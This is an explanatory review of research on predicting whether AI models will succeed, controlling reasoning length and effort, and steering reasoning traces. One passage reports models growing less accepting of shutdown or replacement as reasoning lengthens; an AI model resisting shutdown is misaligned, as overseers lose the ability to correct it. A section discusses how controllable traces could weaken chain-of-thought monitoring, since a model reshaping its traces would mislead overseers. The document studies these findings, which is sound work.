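*Nature* published the study in April 2026. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents the study as resolving the dispute over whether AI can reason, because the two sides' tests demanded very different levels of the same abilities. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on a more demanding one. Microsoft also gives the method's accuracy as about 88% for models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. That figure may be the AUROC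 on familiar tasks, which in 2025 was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama, rather than the share of predictions that were correct. If it is the share of correct predictions, the baseline is high, since GPT-4o solved 71% of the problems and always predicting success would have been right 71% of the time.

### Learning from past successes and failures

A tester can also skip the ratings and train a predictor, called an assessor, directly on a model's past results. For PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues used the results of 41 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions. They converted each question into numbers in four ways and trained three kinds of classifier on each version, for each model, which gave 492 pairs of model and assessor. Each assessor's prediction was based on the question alone, without the model's answer.

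Most of the predictors were little better than guessing, though a few reached an AUROC near 0.7. The assessors that Zhou and colleagues trained on question text did much better on familiar tasks, probably partly because their 63 tasks varied more in difficulty than the questions in a single benchmark.

An assessor with access to the model's internal activations may do better. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) found that a linear formula, applied to the activations before the model began to answer, predicted success more reliably than human difficulty ratings did. But success became harder to predict this way as models reasoned for longer.

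For agents, researchers often use the ability-and-difficulty curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gives each agent one ability number and each task one difficulty number, and reports an AUROC of 0.937. That score comes from the same results used to fit the numbers, so it isn't a forecast. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of defensive software security, used the method on newer agents. The top group, which includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had a 77% chance of solving the task of median difficulty, but even the strongest agent had less than an even chance on 66 of the 250 tasks. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates difficulty from features of the task itself, which extends the method to tasks that no agent has tried.

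### Asking the model for its odds

The method that takes the least compute is to ask the model how likely it is to succeed. *Blind Spots* (2026), for example, shows a model only the task instructions, asks five times for a probability and averages the answers.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. In a second experiment, they offered each model nine programming jobs in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the jobs so that the model could do half of them on average. Accepting every job would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the jobs it could do would earn 50 cents per offer. Claude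 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures to accept only about half the jobs, and its profits rose, although it got no better at telling which jobs it could do. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. The models' choices were reasonable given their own estimates, so the losses came from overestimating their chances of success.

Barkan and colleagues had to switch off reasoning in both experiments, because a reasoning model could have solved the task before giving its estimate. In a third experiment, with 499 longer software tasks, they left reasoning on for some models, and those models predicted their success no better than the others.

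Newer coding agents had the same weakness. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 software tasks. Before each attempt, another copy of the model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. It made a second estimate after seeing the proposed fix. In a variant of the second estimate, the researchers told it to look for bugs first.

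| Model | Tasks solved | Average estimate afterwards | AUROC before | AUROC afterwards | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Showing a model the finished work seemed to make its estimates worse, perhaps because a plausible fix is reassuring. On one task the estimate rose from 45% to 82% when the fix was included, but the fix failed. With 100 tasks, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance (the 95% interval for GPT's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75), but none of the values is high. Rescaling GPT's estimates cut their calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01 without improving discrimination. With so little discrimination, well-calibrated estimates must stay close to 35% on most tasks, which makes them nearly as unhelpful as the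 predictor that always gives 80%.

#### Training a model to give better odds

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, used reinforcement learning to improve the estimates of a 7-billion-parameter agent. At each step of a task the agent stated its confidence c that it would eventually succeed, and part of its reward was

1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The best policy under this rule is to state the true chance. If that is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.79 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.70 and stating 50% earns 0.75.

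In a text-based game of household tasks, the training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts in three environments, the AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. A predictor given only the step number and output length did as well or better in two of the three environments, so much of that rise may have little to do with foresight. After removing this effect, Hathidara still found an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it would probably fail, but it had more trouble telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail.

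### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Even a perfect predictor can't foresee the outcome of a single attempt if the model solves the same task on some attempts and not on others. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with a consistency score, the average over all tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts give only 0.36, and three give 0.04.

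The Princeton team ran 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times each on 165 research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They scored the models on twelve measures of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy improved much more. Consistency was low in every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

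The agents also rated their confidence after each task. Calibration, or how closely their confidence matched their average success rate, had improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude. Discrimination, or how well their confidence separated successes from failures, had generally improved on the customer-service tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models.

Faulty tests can make a model look less predictable than it is. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but 24 contained errors. Calibration improved markedly once the team removed those tasks, because the answer key had marked some correct, confident work as wrong.

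### Accepting only the problems with good odds

In selective use, the model handles only the problems it is likely enough to solve, and a person or another system takes the rest. The tester sets a maximum error rate, then uses one set of problems to find the lowest cutoff for the predicted odds of success that keeps errors among accepted problems within that rate. The tester then uses a fresh set to check whether the error rate stays within the maximum and to measure what share of problems the model can accept.

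In this invented example, a model solves 800 of 1,000 fresh problems. The tester accepts its answers in order of their predicted odds of being correct, highest first.

| Predicted odds | Problems | Solved | Total share accepted | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 297 | 30% | 1.0% |
| 94% | 250 | 235 | 55% | 3.3% |
| 80% | 200 | 160 | 75% | 7.7% |
| 60% | 150 | 90 | 90% | 13.1% |
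| 18% | 100 | 18 | 100% | 20.0% |

With a limit of 10%, the model can be given 75% of the problems, and with a limit of 5% it can be given 55%. A predictor that gave every problem an 80% chance of success would allow none at either limit. The predictor in the table has an AUROC of 0.88, the same as GPT-4o's on familiar tasks in the study by Zhou and colleagues. Even with a predictor this good at separating the problems the model will solve from those it won't, 45% of the problems must go to someone else at the 5% limit.

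PredictaBoard's assessors did much worse. With an error limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and assessor could accept a good share of the MMLU-Pro questions, partly because the models got up to 75% of them right. The share dropped sharply at a 10% limit, and at limits stricter than 5% it was close to zero for every assessor. Results were even worse on BIG-Bench Hard, which the assessors had not trained on.

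The minimum chance of success a user should accept depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of checking. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, checking its answer costs H, and an uncaught error costs L, relying on the model is cheaper when (1 − p) × L is less than H, or equivalently when p is above 1 − H/L. With a $5 check and a $100 error, the user should accept unchecked answers only when the chance of success is above 95%. This rule needs calibrated probabilities as well as good discrimination between problems the model will solve and those it won't.

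For work that a person will review, a 20% limit on the error rate may be enough, since the reviewer mainly uses the odds to decide where to look. For unattended work where errors would have moderate consequences, a reasonable standard for calling a model's reasoning predictable is an error rate below 5% with at least half the problems accepted. Where an error could be dangerous or irreversible, the limit should be 1% or lower. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable for unsupervised work.

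The tester also needs enough problems to show that the model meets the limit. In the example, 18 errors among 550 accepted problems are barely enough to give 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. Three errors among 300 don't establish a 1% limit, because they are consistent with a true rate as high as 2.6%. Establishing that limit would take about 300 accepted problems with no errors.

A very accurate model can meet a moderate limit on its error rate without any predictor. GPT-5 answered nearly 99% of the law school admission questions correctly, so a user could accept every answer to similar questions under a 5% limit. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested solved at most 35% of their tasks and could barely predict which ones, so they would probably have to decline almost every task to meet the same limit.

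## Testing whether the amount of reasoning can be set

A user who can't predict whether a model will solve a problem may still be able to improve the odds by having it reason for longer. The length of the reasoning trace is also the easiest part of a model's reasoning to test for control, because the requested length and the actual length can both be given in tokens. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind autopilots and cruise control, has exact terms for what such a test should show.

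### Reachable targets and controllable models

A target is reachable from a given starting point if some setting of the lever brings the system to it. A system is strictly controllable over a set of targets if it can reach every one of them from every starting point. Researchers who study language models relax this definition by accepting results within a stated tolerance of the target and by requiring success in nearly all cases instead of all.

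Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, applied these ideas to prompts. Their starting points were passages from Wikipedia, the lever was a short prompt in front of the passage, and the target was the next token the model would produce. They call a model k-ε controllable on a set of passages and targets if

Pr(no prompt of k tokens or fewer produces the target) ≤ ε

If a model meets this standard with k = 10 and ε = 0.03, a prompt of at most ten tokens exists for at least 97% of the targets.

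The researchers ran a program on three models with 7 to 40 billion parameters to search for prompts that made a target token the model's most likely next token. When the target was the token that actually came next in the passage, the program found such a prompt of ten tokens or fewer more than 97% of the time. When the target was one of the 75 tokens the model had ranked most likely, it succeeded at least 85% of the time. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole range, from most to least likely, it succeeded 46% of the time on one of the smaller models. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

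A failed search doesn't prove that a target is unreachable, so these figures are minimums. Bhargava and colleagues also proved an upper limit on what prompts can reach, for a single attention layer (the part of the network that passes information between tokens). If the passage alone moves the layer's output too far from the target, no prompt of k tokens can correct the difference. The distance that counts as too far grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts leave fewer targets out of reach.

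The experiment covers one token of output, whereas a reasoning trace can run to thousands. The researchers left chains of thought to future work. Their search program also needed access to the model's weights, which users of commercial models don't have.

#### Estimating reach from samples

Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, present a toolkit from Apple that needs only a model's outputs. The tester chooses something measurable, such as length or formality, divides its range into N bins, and draws requests at random from those a user might make. If a bin comes up with probability p on each run, the chance that it never appears in m runs is (1 − p)^m. To have confidence 1 − δ of seeing every bin that comes up at least that often, the tester needs

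m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p)

and at least N runs. With ten bins, p = 5% and 95% confidence, m is 104. A bin that is missing after 104 runs is therefore one that these requests hardly ever reach.

That covers a single starting text. A second formula gives the number of starting texts needed to find the bins that most of them can reach. If "most" means 90%, and the tester allows 5% for each of two kinds of error, the test needs 57 texts. Each text needs 182 runs to keep the overall confidence at about 90%, for a total of roughly 10,000 runs. The method is practical for short outputs but takes a lot of computation for long reasoning traces.

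Cheng and colleagues asked small models to write stories at a requested level of formality, from 0 to 1, and gave them up to five turns to reach that level. None of three models could reach the whole range without examples in the prompt, but two could with five examples. The models often overshot after feedback, even though the feedback stated both the requested score and the actual one.

A model can also reach every target without doing what the user asks. For example, a request for 0.2 might produce 0.6, while only a request for 0.9 produces 0.2. The toolkit therefore measures calibration separately. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, not much better than the 0.33 expected from scores picked at random. Calibration also varied by task. One Gemma model was poorly calibrated on formality but almost perfect when asked for a string of one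 to ten characters.

Both studies test whether a suitable setting exists, but not how an ordinary user would find it or what else it changes. A prompt that makes a model write exactly 2,000 tokens of reasoning would count as a success even if the reasoning became useless. GenCtrl's guarantees apply only to the requests, starting texts and measurement the tester chose, so a new prompt template needs a new test.

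### Ways to set a reasoning budget

A reasoning budget is the number of reasoning tokens a user or developer asks a model to use. The crudest way to impose one is to intervene while the model is writing. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces, then controlled the length of its reasoning by a method called budget forcing. When the trace reaches the limit, a program inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to give its best answer so far. To lengthen a trace, the program replaces that marker with the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" was added, it reread the question and corrected the count to three.

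A developer can instead train the model to follow a number. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, took the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepScaleR model and added an instruction to each training problem to think for N tokens, with N chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. They then ran reinforcement learning with the reward

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |N − tokens written|

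The reward drops by 0.3 when an answer misses the requested length by 1,000 tokens. A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long therefore receives 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length receives 0. The penalty trains the model to match the requested length without making length more important than correctness.

This reward also pushes the model to use its full quota on easy problems. A second version treats N as a maximum. A wrong answer earns nothing whatever its length, a correct answer exactly at the limit earns 0.5, and a correct answer 1,000 tokens under the limit earns 0.8. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes applying both rewards to a Korean reasoning model, with budgets of up to 16,384 tokens. Other methods let the model choose its budget. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) lists SelfBudgeter, which learns to predict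 a suitable budget for each question and then keep to it.

#### Effort settings

Companies now commonly offer named levels of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists five for that model: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. The cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol has the same five and defaults to medium. Users can ask for more or less reasoning, but they can't request a specific amount, such as 3,000 tokens. Five levels can produce at most five average lengths on any fixed set of problems, so users can't hit most exact targets.

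The same named level also produces different amounts of thinking on different models, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, Anthropic's prompting guide in Korean. The guide tells users who have already compared the levels on Claude Fable 5 to compare them again on Claude Fable 5.1.

Anthropic says its setting applies by design to all of a model's output, including the final text and any calls to software tools. At lower effort, a model makes fewer tool calls and words them more tersely. The Korean guide lists a related problem in which the model at low effort answers from memory instead of searching. A drop in accuracy at low effort may come as much from less research as from less reasoning. To separate the two, a tester should record tool calls as well as tokens.

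### Measuring whether the model follows the request

Muennighoff and colleagues proposed three measures for comparing such methods. The tester runs the same benchmark several times with different budgets and records each run's average trace length and accuracy.

- Control is the share of runs whose average length stays within the limits set in advance, usually just an upper limit.
- Scaling is the slope of accuracy against length, averaged over every pair of runs.
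- Performance is the best accuracy reached in any run.

They applied these measures to a version of their model trained to follow token limits. The table shows its results on the 30 AIME 2024 questions, first with the limit only stated in the prompt and then with budget forcing added.

| Limit | Tokens, prompt only | Accuracy | Tokens, with forcing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 7,939 | 26.7% | 1,024 | 3.3% |
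| 2,048 | 7,158 | 30.0% | 2,048 | 30.0% |
| 4,096 | 8,263 | 33.3% | 4,031 | 33.3% |
| 8,192 | 7,108 | 33.3% | 5,664 | 33.3% |
| 16,384 | 7,500 | 40.0% | 6,330 | 40.0% |

The prompt had almost no effect on length. The model wrote between 7,000 and 8,300 tokens whatever the limit, yet its control score was 40%, because the two runs with the highest limits stayed within them. Forcing raised the score to 100%, but at the lowest limit it severely reduced the model's ability, and the model solved only one question in 30.

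Other instructions worked little better. When the researchers limited steps instead of tokens, the model wrote longer steps under tighter limits, averaging 96 tokens per step with a limit of 16 steps and 56 with a limit of 256. When the original model was told to think only briefly, its traces on AIME grew from 6,109 tokens, the length with no instruction, to 8,033, and its accuracy fell from 50% to 30%.

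#### A worked example

Suppose a tester asks a model for four different lengths and gets these invented results:

| Requested | Written | Error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | −10% | 30% |
| 2,000 | 2,100 | +5% | 42% |
| 4,000 | 3,200 | −20% | 50% |
| 8,000 | 3,400 | −58% | 50% |

Three of the four runs stay within the requested length, so the control score is 75%. The average slope is 6.7 percentage points per 1,000 tokens, and the best accuracy is 50%.

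The control score wrongly penalises the second run for going 5% over its budget and passes the fourth, which used less than half of its budget. If the user wanted the requested length within 10%, the first two runs succeeded and the last two failed. Longer requests do produce longer traces, but doubling the request from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens added only 200 tokens. The model seems to have a ceiling near 3,400 tokens.

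Below the ceiling, users can easily correct for poor calibration. For example, a user who wants 3,000 tokens could ask for about 3,600. But adjusting the request won't produce 6,000 tokens, because none of the requests comes close to that length. The control claim therefore fails only in that users can't reach the top of the range.

The model did nothing wrong by finishing early if the 8,000 tokens were meant as a limit. But if the user wanted a better chance on a hard problem, the setting stopped working while half the problems were still unsolved. In Apple's puzzle study, the reasoning traces also got shorter just as the models began to fail. Budget forcing can make a model reason past its usual stopping point, but Muennighoff and colleagues found that blocking the end of the trace too often could send it into repetitive loops.

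#### What averages and slopes hide

The average length of a model's reasoning traces can match the requested length even when individual traces miss it widely. On mathematics problems, the average length of L1's traces was within about 3% of the target, partly because traces that were too long offset those that were too short. The typical (root-mean-square) error on a single trace was 18%. Another 500 steps of training cut this error to 10% but slightly lowered accuracy at the longest lengths.

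Control was also weaker on subjects outside the training set. The average error in trace length was 21% on science and law school admission questions and 41% on a test of general knowledge. The larger errors on the knowledge test came mainly when Aggarwal and Welleck asked for long traces, probably because the questions needed little reasoning. After the extra training, the average errors fell to 11% and 24%.

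A steep slope isn't always a good sign. Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with budget forcing applied to the model they started from. L1 had the gentler slope, 0.24 against 0.37, because it did much better with small budgets, leading by 20 to 25 percentage points at 512 and 1,024 tokens. Cutting a trace off in the middle loses many correct answers that a model trained to be brief can still reach, which makes the slope steeper. Readers need to see the whole curve as well as the three measures.

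Length also misses any reasoning that a model doesn't write out, and by late 2026 models could solve more hard problems without visible working.

### When more reasoning helps, and when it does harm

Longer traces generally improve accuracy on competition mathematics. Each doubling of trace length added about the same number of points to L1's accuracy. In one example, L1 was asked to use 512 tokens on a problem about complex numbers. It added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600, and its final answer was wrong. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and the right answer. Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in L1's long traces as in its short ones.

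The evidence that models benefit from reasoning past the point where they would normally stop is weaker. Adding "Wait" when the s1 model would have stopped raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50% to 57%, a difference of two questions, and the gains then levelled off. Making it continue twice left its score on 500 other competition problems unchanged at 93%.

On easy tasks, extra reasoning often makes no difference. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) found that models stayed highly accurate on standard arithmetic tests, including GSM8K, however long they reasoned. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) calls such surplus reasoning verbose rather than harmful, and notes earlier findings that testers could sometimes remove the whole trace without loss. Verbose reasoning still costs money. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) points out that generating 8,000 tokens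 costs 16 times as much as generating 500.

#### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues looked for cases where longer reasoning lowers accuracy by designing tasks with distractions. In one kind of question, you have an apple and an orange and must work out how many fruits you have, but the question also includes irrelevant probabilities or computer code. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 almost always answered two. As its reasoning grew longer, its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with the probabilities and to about 80% with the code. The probabilities had little effect on OpenAI's o3, and its accuracy improved with longer reasoning when the distraction was code.

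Familiar wording also caused problems. One question mentions the 50.7% chance that two people in a room share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The models tried to apply the solution to the birthday paradox. On this question, o3 did better when the researchers added more distractions, apparently because these made the paradox harder to recognise.

In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied more on sleep and stress as it reasoned for longer, and less on hours of study, which best predicted the real grades. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely prevented this. A user who sees accuracy fall with longer reasoning may therefore be able to fix the problem by changing the prompt instead of reducing the amount of reasoning.

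More reasoning also changed some answers to questions that don't test accuracy. When asked how it would feel about being shut down or replaced, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted this in 60% of its answers without extended reasoning and 47% with the largest budget. For o3 the figure rose slightly, from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed no clear trend, but the shutdown result is a reason to test a model's behaviour at every effort level a company intends to sell.

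#### Does the length cause the errors?

A model may write a long trace when it is already lost, so a link between length and accuracy does not show that length affects accuracy. Muennighoff and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly, kept only those below a length limit, and found that accuracy was higher with stricter limits. They suggest that the short traces were mostly those in which the model had found the right approach at once, while the long ones contained mistakes and backtracking. Cutting the long traces short would not have corrected those mistakes.

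Gema and colleagues ran their tests in two ways, which helps to separate the explanations. In one, they let each model choose how long to reason, then compared the shorter and longer of its five answers to each question. In the other, they requested different reasoning budgets. When the models chose for themselves, Claude Opus 4, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 all became less accurate on logic puzzles as their reasoning got longer. As the requested budget grew, Claude's accuracy rose, fell and recovered, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles. DeepSeek-R1's worst drop on the counting questions, from 70% to 30%, also appeared only when it chose its own length.

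Claude's decline on the counting questions appeared both ways, so it is the better evidence that asking for more reasoning can do harm. But the request changed the prompt as well as the length of the reasoning, and may have encouraged the model to look for complications. The length requested was only modestly related to the actual length. All the models date from 2025 or earlier. The researchers built the tasks to expose this weakness, so the results don't show how often it affects ordinary work.

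#### Accuracy at each effort level

A useful test of current models would report accuracy and actual token use at every effort level. Headline scores usually cover only one level. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, compares models at the highest effort available for each. A buyer can't tell from such a score whether medium effort would do almost as well, or whether accuracy peaked below maximum effort.

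Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises programmers to raise the effort level if the model skipped a file or didn't run the tests. If the model had all the information it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, it advises them to choose a more capable model. This is consistent with the effort level controlling thoroughness more than ability, though Anthropic presents the advice as guidance, not as an experimental result.

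Users can draw their own curve by running the same problems at each level. Counting the answers that change in each direction, as *When More Thinking Hurts* does, shows how many correct answers became wrong, which an average can hide. Suppose moving from medium to high effort corrects 8 answers out of 100 and spoils 3. The net gain is 5 points, but its standard error is about 3.3 points, so it could easily be chance. With the same proportions over 500 problems (40 answers corrected and 15 spoiled), the standard error would be about 1.5 points and the gain would be clear.

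## Testing whether the manner of reasoning can be directed

Besides setting the length of a trace, a user may want to control how the model reasons within it, for example by having it reason in French or check each result before answering. The two main methods are to instruct the model and to alter its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it works. Any user can write an instruction, but changing activations requires access to the model's internals. To count as control, either method must have a graded effect on a target named in advance, and that effect must carry over to new tasks and leave other abilities intact.

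### Rules that a program can check

Judges may disagree about whether a trace is careful, but not about whether it contains a comma. Kwon, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIF*, therefore paired 300 questions in mathematics, science and common sense with one of six simple rules for the trace:

- write only in a named language;
- stay under a word limit;
- finish with a given disclaimer;
- use JSON, a structured data format;
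- use only capital letters;
- use no commas.

A program checked whether each trace followed its rule. The researchers then repeated the test with the same questions and rules, but applied each rule to the working in the main response instead of the trace. A model that follows a rule in its response but breaks it in its trace can't simply have misunderstood the rule.

Six open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and two from OpenAI, followed the instructions in 57.3% of responses but only 15.6% of traces. The best of them, a large Qwen3 model, did so in 78.7% of responses and 25.0% of traces. Compliance varied widely by rule. No model produced a trace in JSON or in capitals, but DeepSeek-R1 followed the language rule every time, perhaps because its developers had rewarded it for keeping to one language during training. The word limit needs a different baseline from the other rules because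 Kwon and colleagues chose a length that 20% of traces would meet without any instruction. Compliance of 20% on that rule therefore means that the instruction had no effect.

Models also followed instructions less often on harder questions. Across the five sources of questions, accuracy and compliance in the trace had an average correlation of 0.78. With only five points per model, one model's correlation would have to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, but the correlation was positive for all six models and stayed positive after the researchers controlled for trace length.

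Telling a model that its trace had broken the rule and letting it try again raised compliance by an average of 16.6 percentage points. No model reached 45%, and part of the gain came from second attempts being shorter, which helps with the word limit. Training OpenAI's smaller model on 238 examples of compliant traces raised its compliance from 11% to 27%, while its accuracy fell from 77% to 73%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A longer run with 715 more examples raised compliance to 44% but lowered accuracy to 68%, a drop less likely to be due to chance.

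More recent models have trouble with an even simpler instruction, to give the answer and nothing else. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested six models on yes-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With its thinking mode switched off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash still wrote out its reasoning in 99.9% of open-ended responses. Across five models with thinking fully disabled, a strict instruction raised the share of open-ended responses containing only an answer from almost zero to about 40%, but accuracy fell by about 15 points. Accuracy was fairly stable on the other two kinds of question. The models needed the working to answer open-ended questions, so the open-ended result looks more like a conflict between following the instruction and answering correctly than a simple failure to follow instructions.

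### Does training for reasoning weaken obedience?

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, suspected that training models to be good at mathematics also makes them worse at following instructions. Their benchmark, MathIF, gives models 420 mathematics problems, each with one to three rules from a set of 15, such as a required language, a number of bullet points or a fixed closing phrase. Unlike ReasonIF, it tests the response rather than the trace specifically. A response passes only if it obeys every rule. The best of 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, passed 50.7% of the time.

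Comparing finished models can't show what caused the disobedience, so Fu and colleagues also tested four base models before and after training them. The clearest result came from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training | Obeyed every rule | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating worked solutions | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then RL | 7.6% | 32.8% |
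| RL only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| RL only, with a small reward for format | 14.5% | 24.8% |

This model's loss of obedience is too large to be chance, except in the last row. The other three models obeyed at most 10% of the time before training, so their rates could not fall much, and most of their changes were within the margin of error. Fu and colleagues' training experiments firmly support a conflict between reasoning and obedience for only one model, although the paper describes the conflict as general.

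They also found that models followed the rules less often in responses with longer traces. Hard problems may contribute to this, since they produce long traces and may also make the model less likely to follow the rules. Length itself also seems to matter. When the researchers used budget forcing to lengthen a small model's traces on school mathematics problems, the model followed fewer and fewer of the individual rules. This may be because more text separates the rule from the answer. Repeating the rule at the end of the trace raised Qwen3-32B's pass rate for following rules from 43.8% to 59.3%, but the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

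#### Correcting only the first mistake

A training method from November 2026 suggests that the conflict is mostly avoidable. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had a model write a trace and used an editor (a program or GPT-5, depending on the rule) to find the first place where the trace broke the rule. The editor replaced as little text as possible, usually one or two tokens, and the model continued from there. The editor corrected any later violations in the same way. The researchers then trained the model to produce the corrected tokens, with a penalty for drifting from its original behaviour elsewhere.

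In the "fixed" version of the method, the researchers collected all the edits beforehand. In the "updated" version, they kept collecting new ones as the model improved. For Qwen3-32B, the table compares both versions with imitating complete GPT-5 responses and with RL that rewards obeying.

| Test | Before | Imitation | RL | Edits, fixed | Edits, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonIF | 13% | 92% | 64% | 87% | 97% |
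| Same rules, different kind of prompt | 21% | 97% | 80% | 97% | 95% |
| New rules | 2% | 63% | 30% | 68% | 34% |
| Olympiad problems, no rule | 61% | 43% | 60% | 57% | 59% |

Imitation made the model follow the rules but badly damaged its mathematics. The updated edits gave nearly perfect compliance and lowered the score on the 400 olympiad problems by about 2 points, which is within the margin of error. The weak result is in the third row, where the new rules required a draft answer inside the trace, a fixed series of sections, or a comparison of two approaches. A model that had learned to avoid commas followed these rules only 34% of the time, so much of what it had learned was six particular habits.

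Capital letters and commas also have little to do with the substance of reasoning. In a further experiment, the researchers trained the model to draft a response, review it against a requirement such as a forbidden word, and revise it if necessary. The original model never completed this procedure when asked, while the trained model did so in 92% of responses. On the kinds of requirement used in training, the trained model met 96% of single requirements, up from 85%, but on other kinds its score fell from 93% to 91%. Its reviews were also poor. Of 631 drafts that broke a requirement, the model identified and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions worked, so it repaired about one bad draft in nine. Checking only that a review was present would therefore greatly overstate the model's ability to correct its drafts.

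### Controlled by whom?

A reasoning trace can be "controllable" in two senses. The user may be able to get it in the form they ask for, or the model may be able to shape it to suit some aim of its own. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models follow instructions far less well in their traces than in their answers. It argued that this is good because traces that models can't easily reshape are more trustworthy evidence for overseers. The same low score can therefore disappoint a user who wants the trace in JSON and reassure a safety team. A developer who trains a model to follow instructions in its traces should check whether the traces are still a reliable guide to what the model is doing.

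### Finding and adding a steering vector

The second method changes the model's activations and leaves the prompt as it is. A token's activations at one layer can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the points for one behaviour tend to lie to one side of the rest, moving a point in that direction may produce more of the behaviour. This direction is called a steering vector.

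Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for such directions in three small models that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. One target was backtracking, where a model drops its current approach and tries another. The procedure was as follows:

1. Collect reasoning traces on 500 varied tasks and have GPT-4o label the passages that show each behaviour.
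2. At every layer, average the activations over the backtracking passages, including the token just before each one, where the model "decides" to backtrack.
3. Subtract the average activation over the whole dataset. The difference is that layer's candidate vector.
4. Rescale the candidate so that it is as long as the overall average activation.
5. Estimate how much adding the candidate at each layer would change the model's next-token probabilities, and pick the layer with the largest effect. The researchers skipped early layers where the vector mostly reflected particular words.
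6. While the model works on a new task, add the vector to its activations at that layer, or subtract it to get less of the behaviour.

With a strength λ, the last step is

new activation = old activation + λ × steering vector

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average activation is (3.6, 3.2) in backtracking passages and (3, 4) overall. The difference is (0.6, −0.8), which has length 1. The overall average has length 5, so rescaling the difference to that length gives (3, −4). If the current activation is (2, 5), steering with λ = 0.5 moves it to (3.5, 3), and λ = −0.5 moves it to (0.5, 7).

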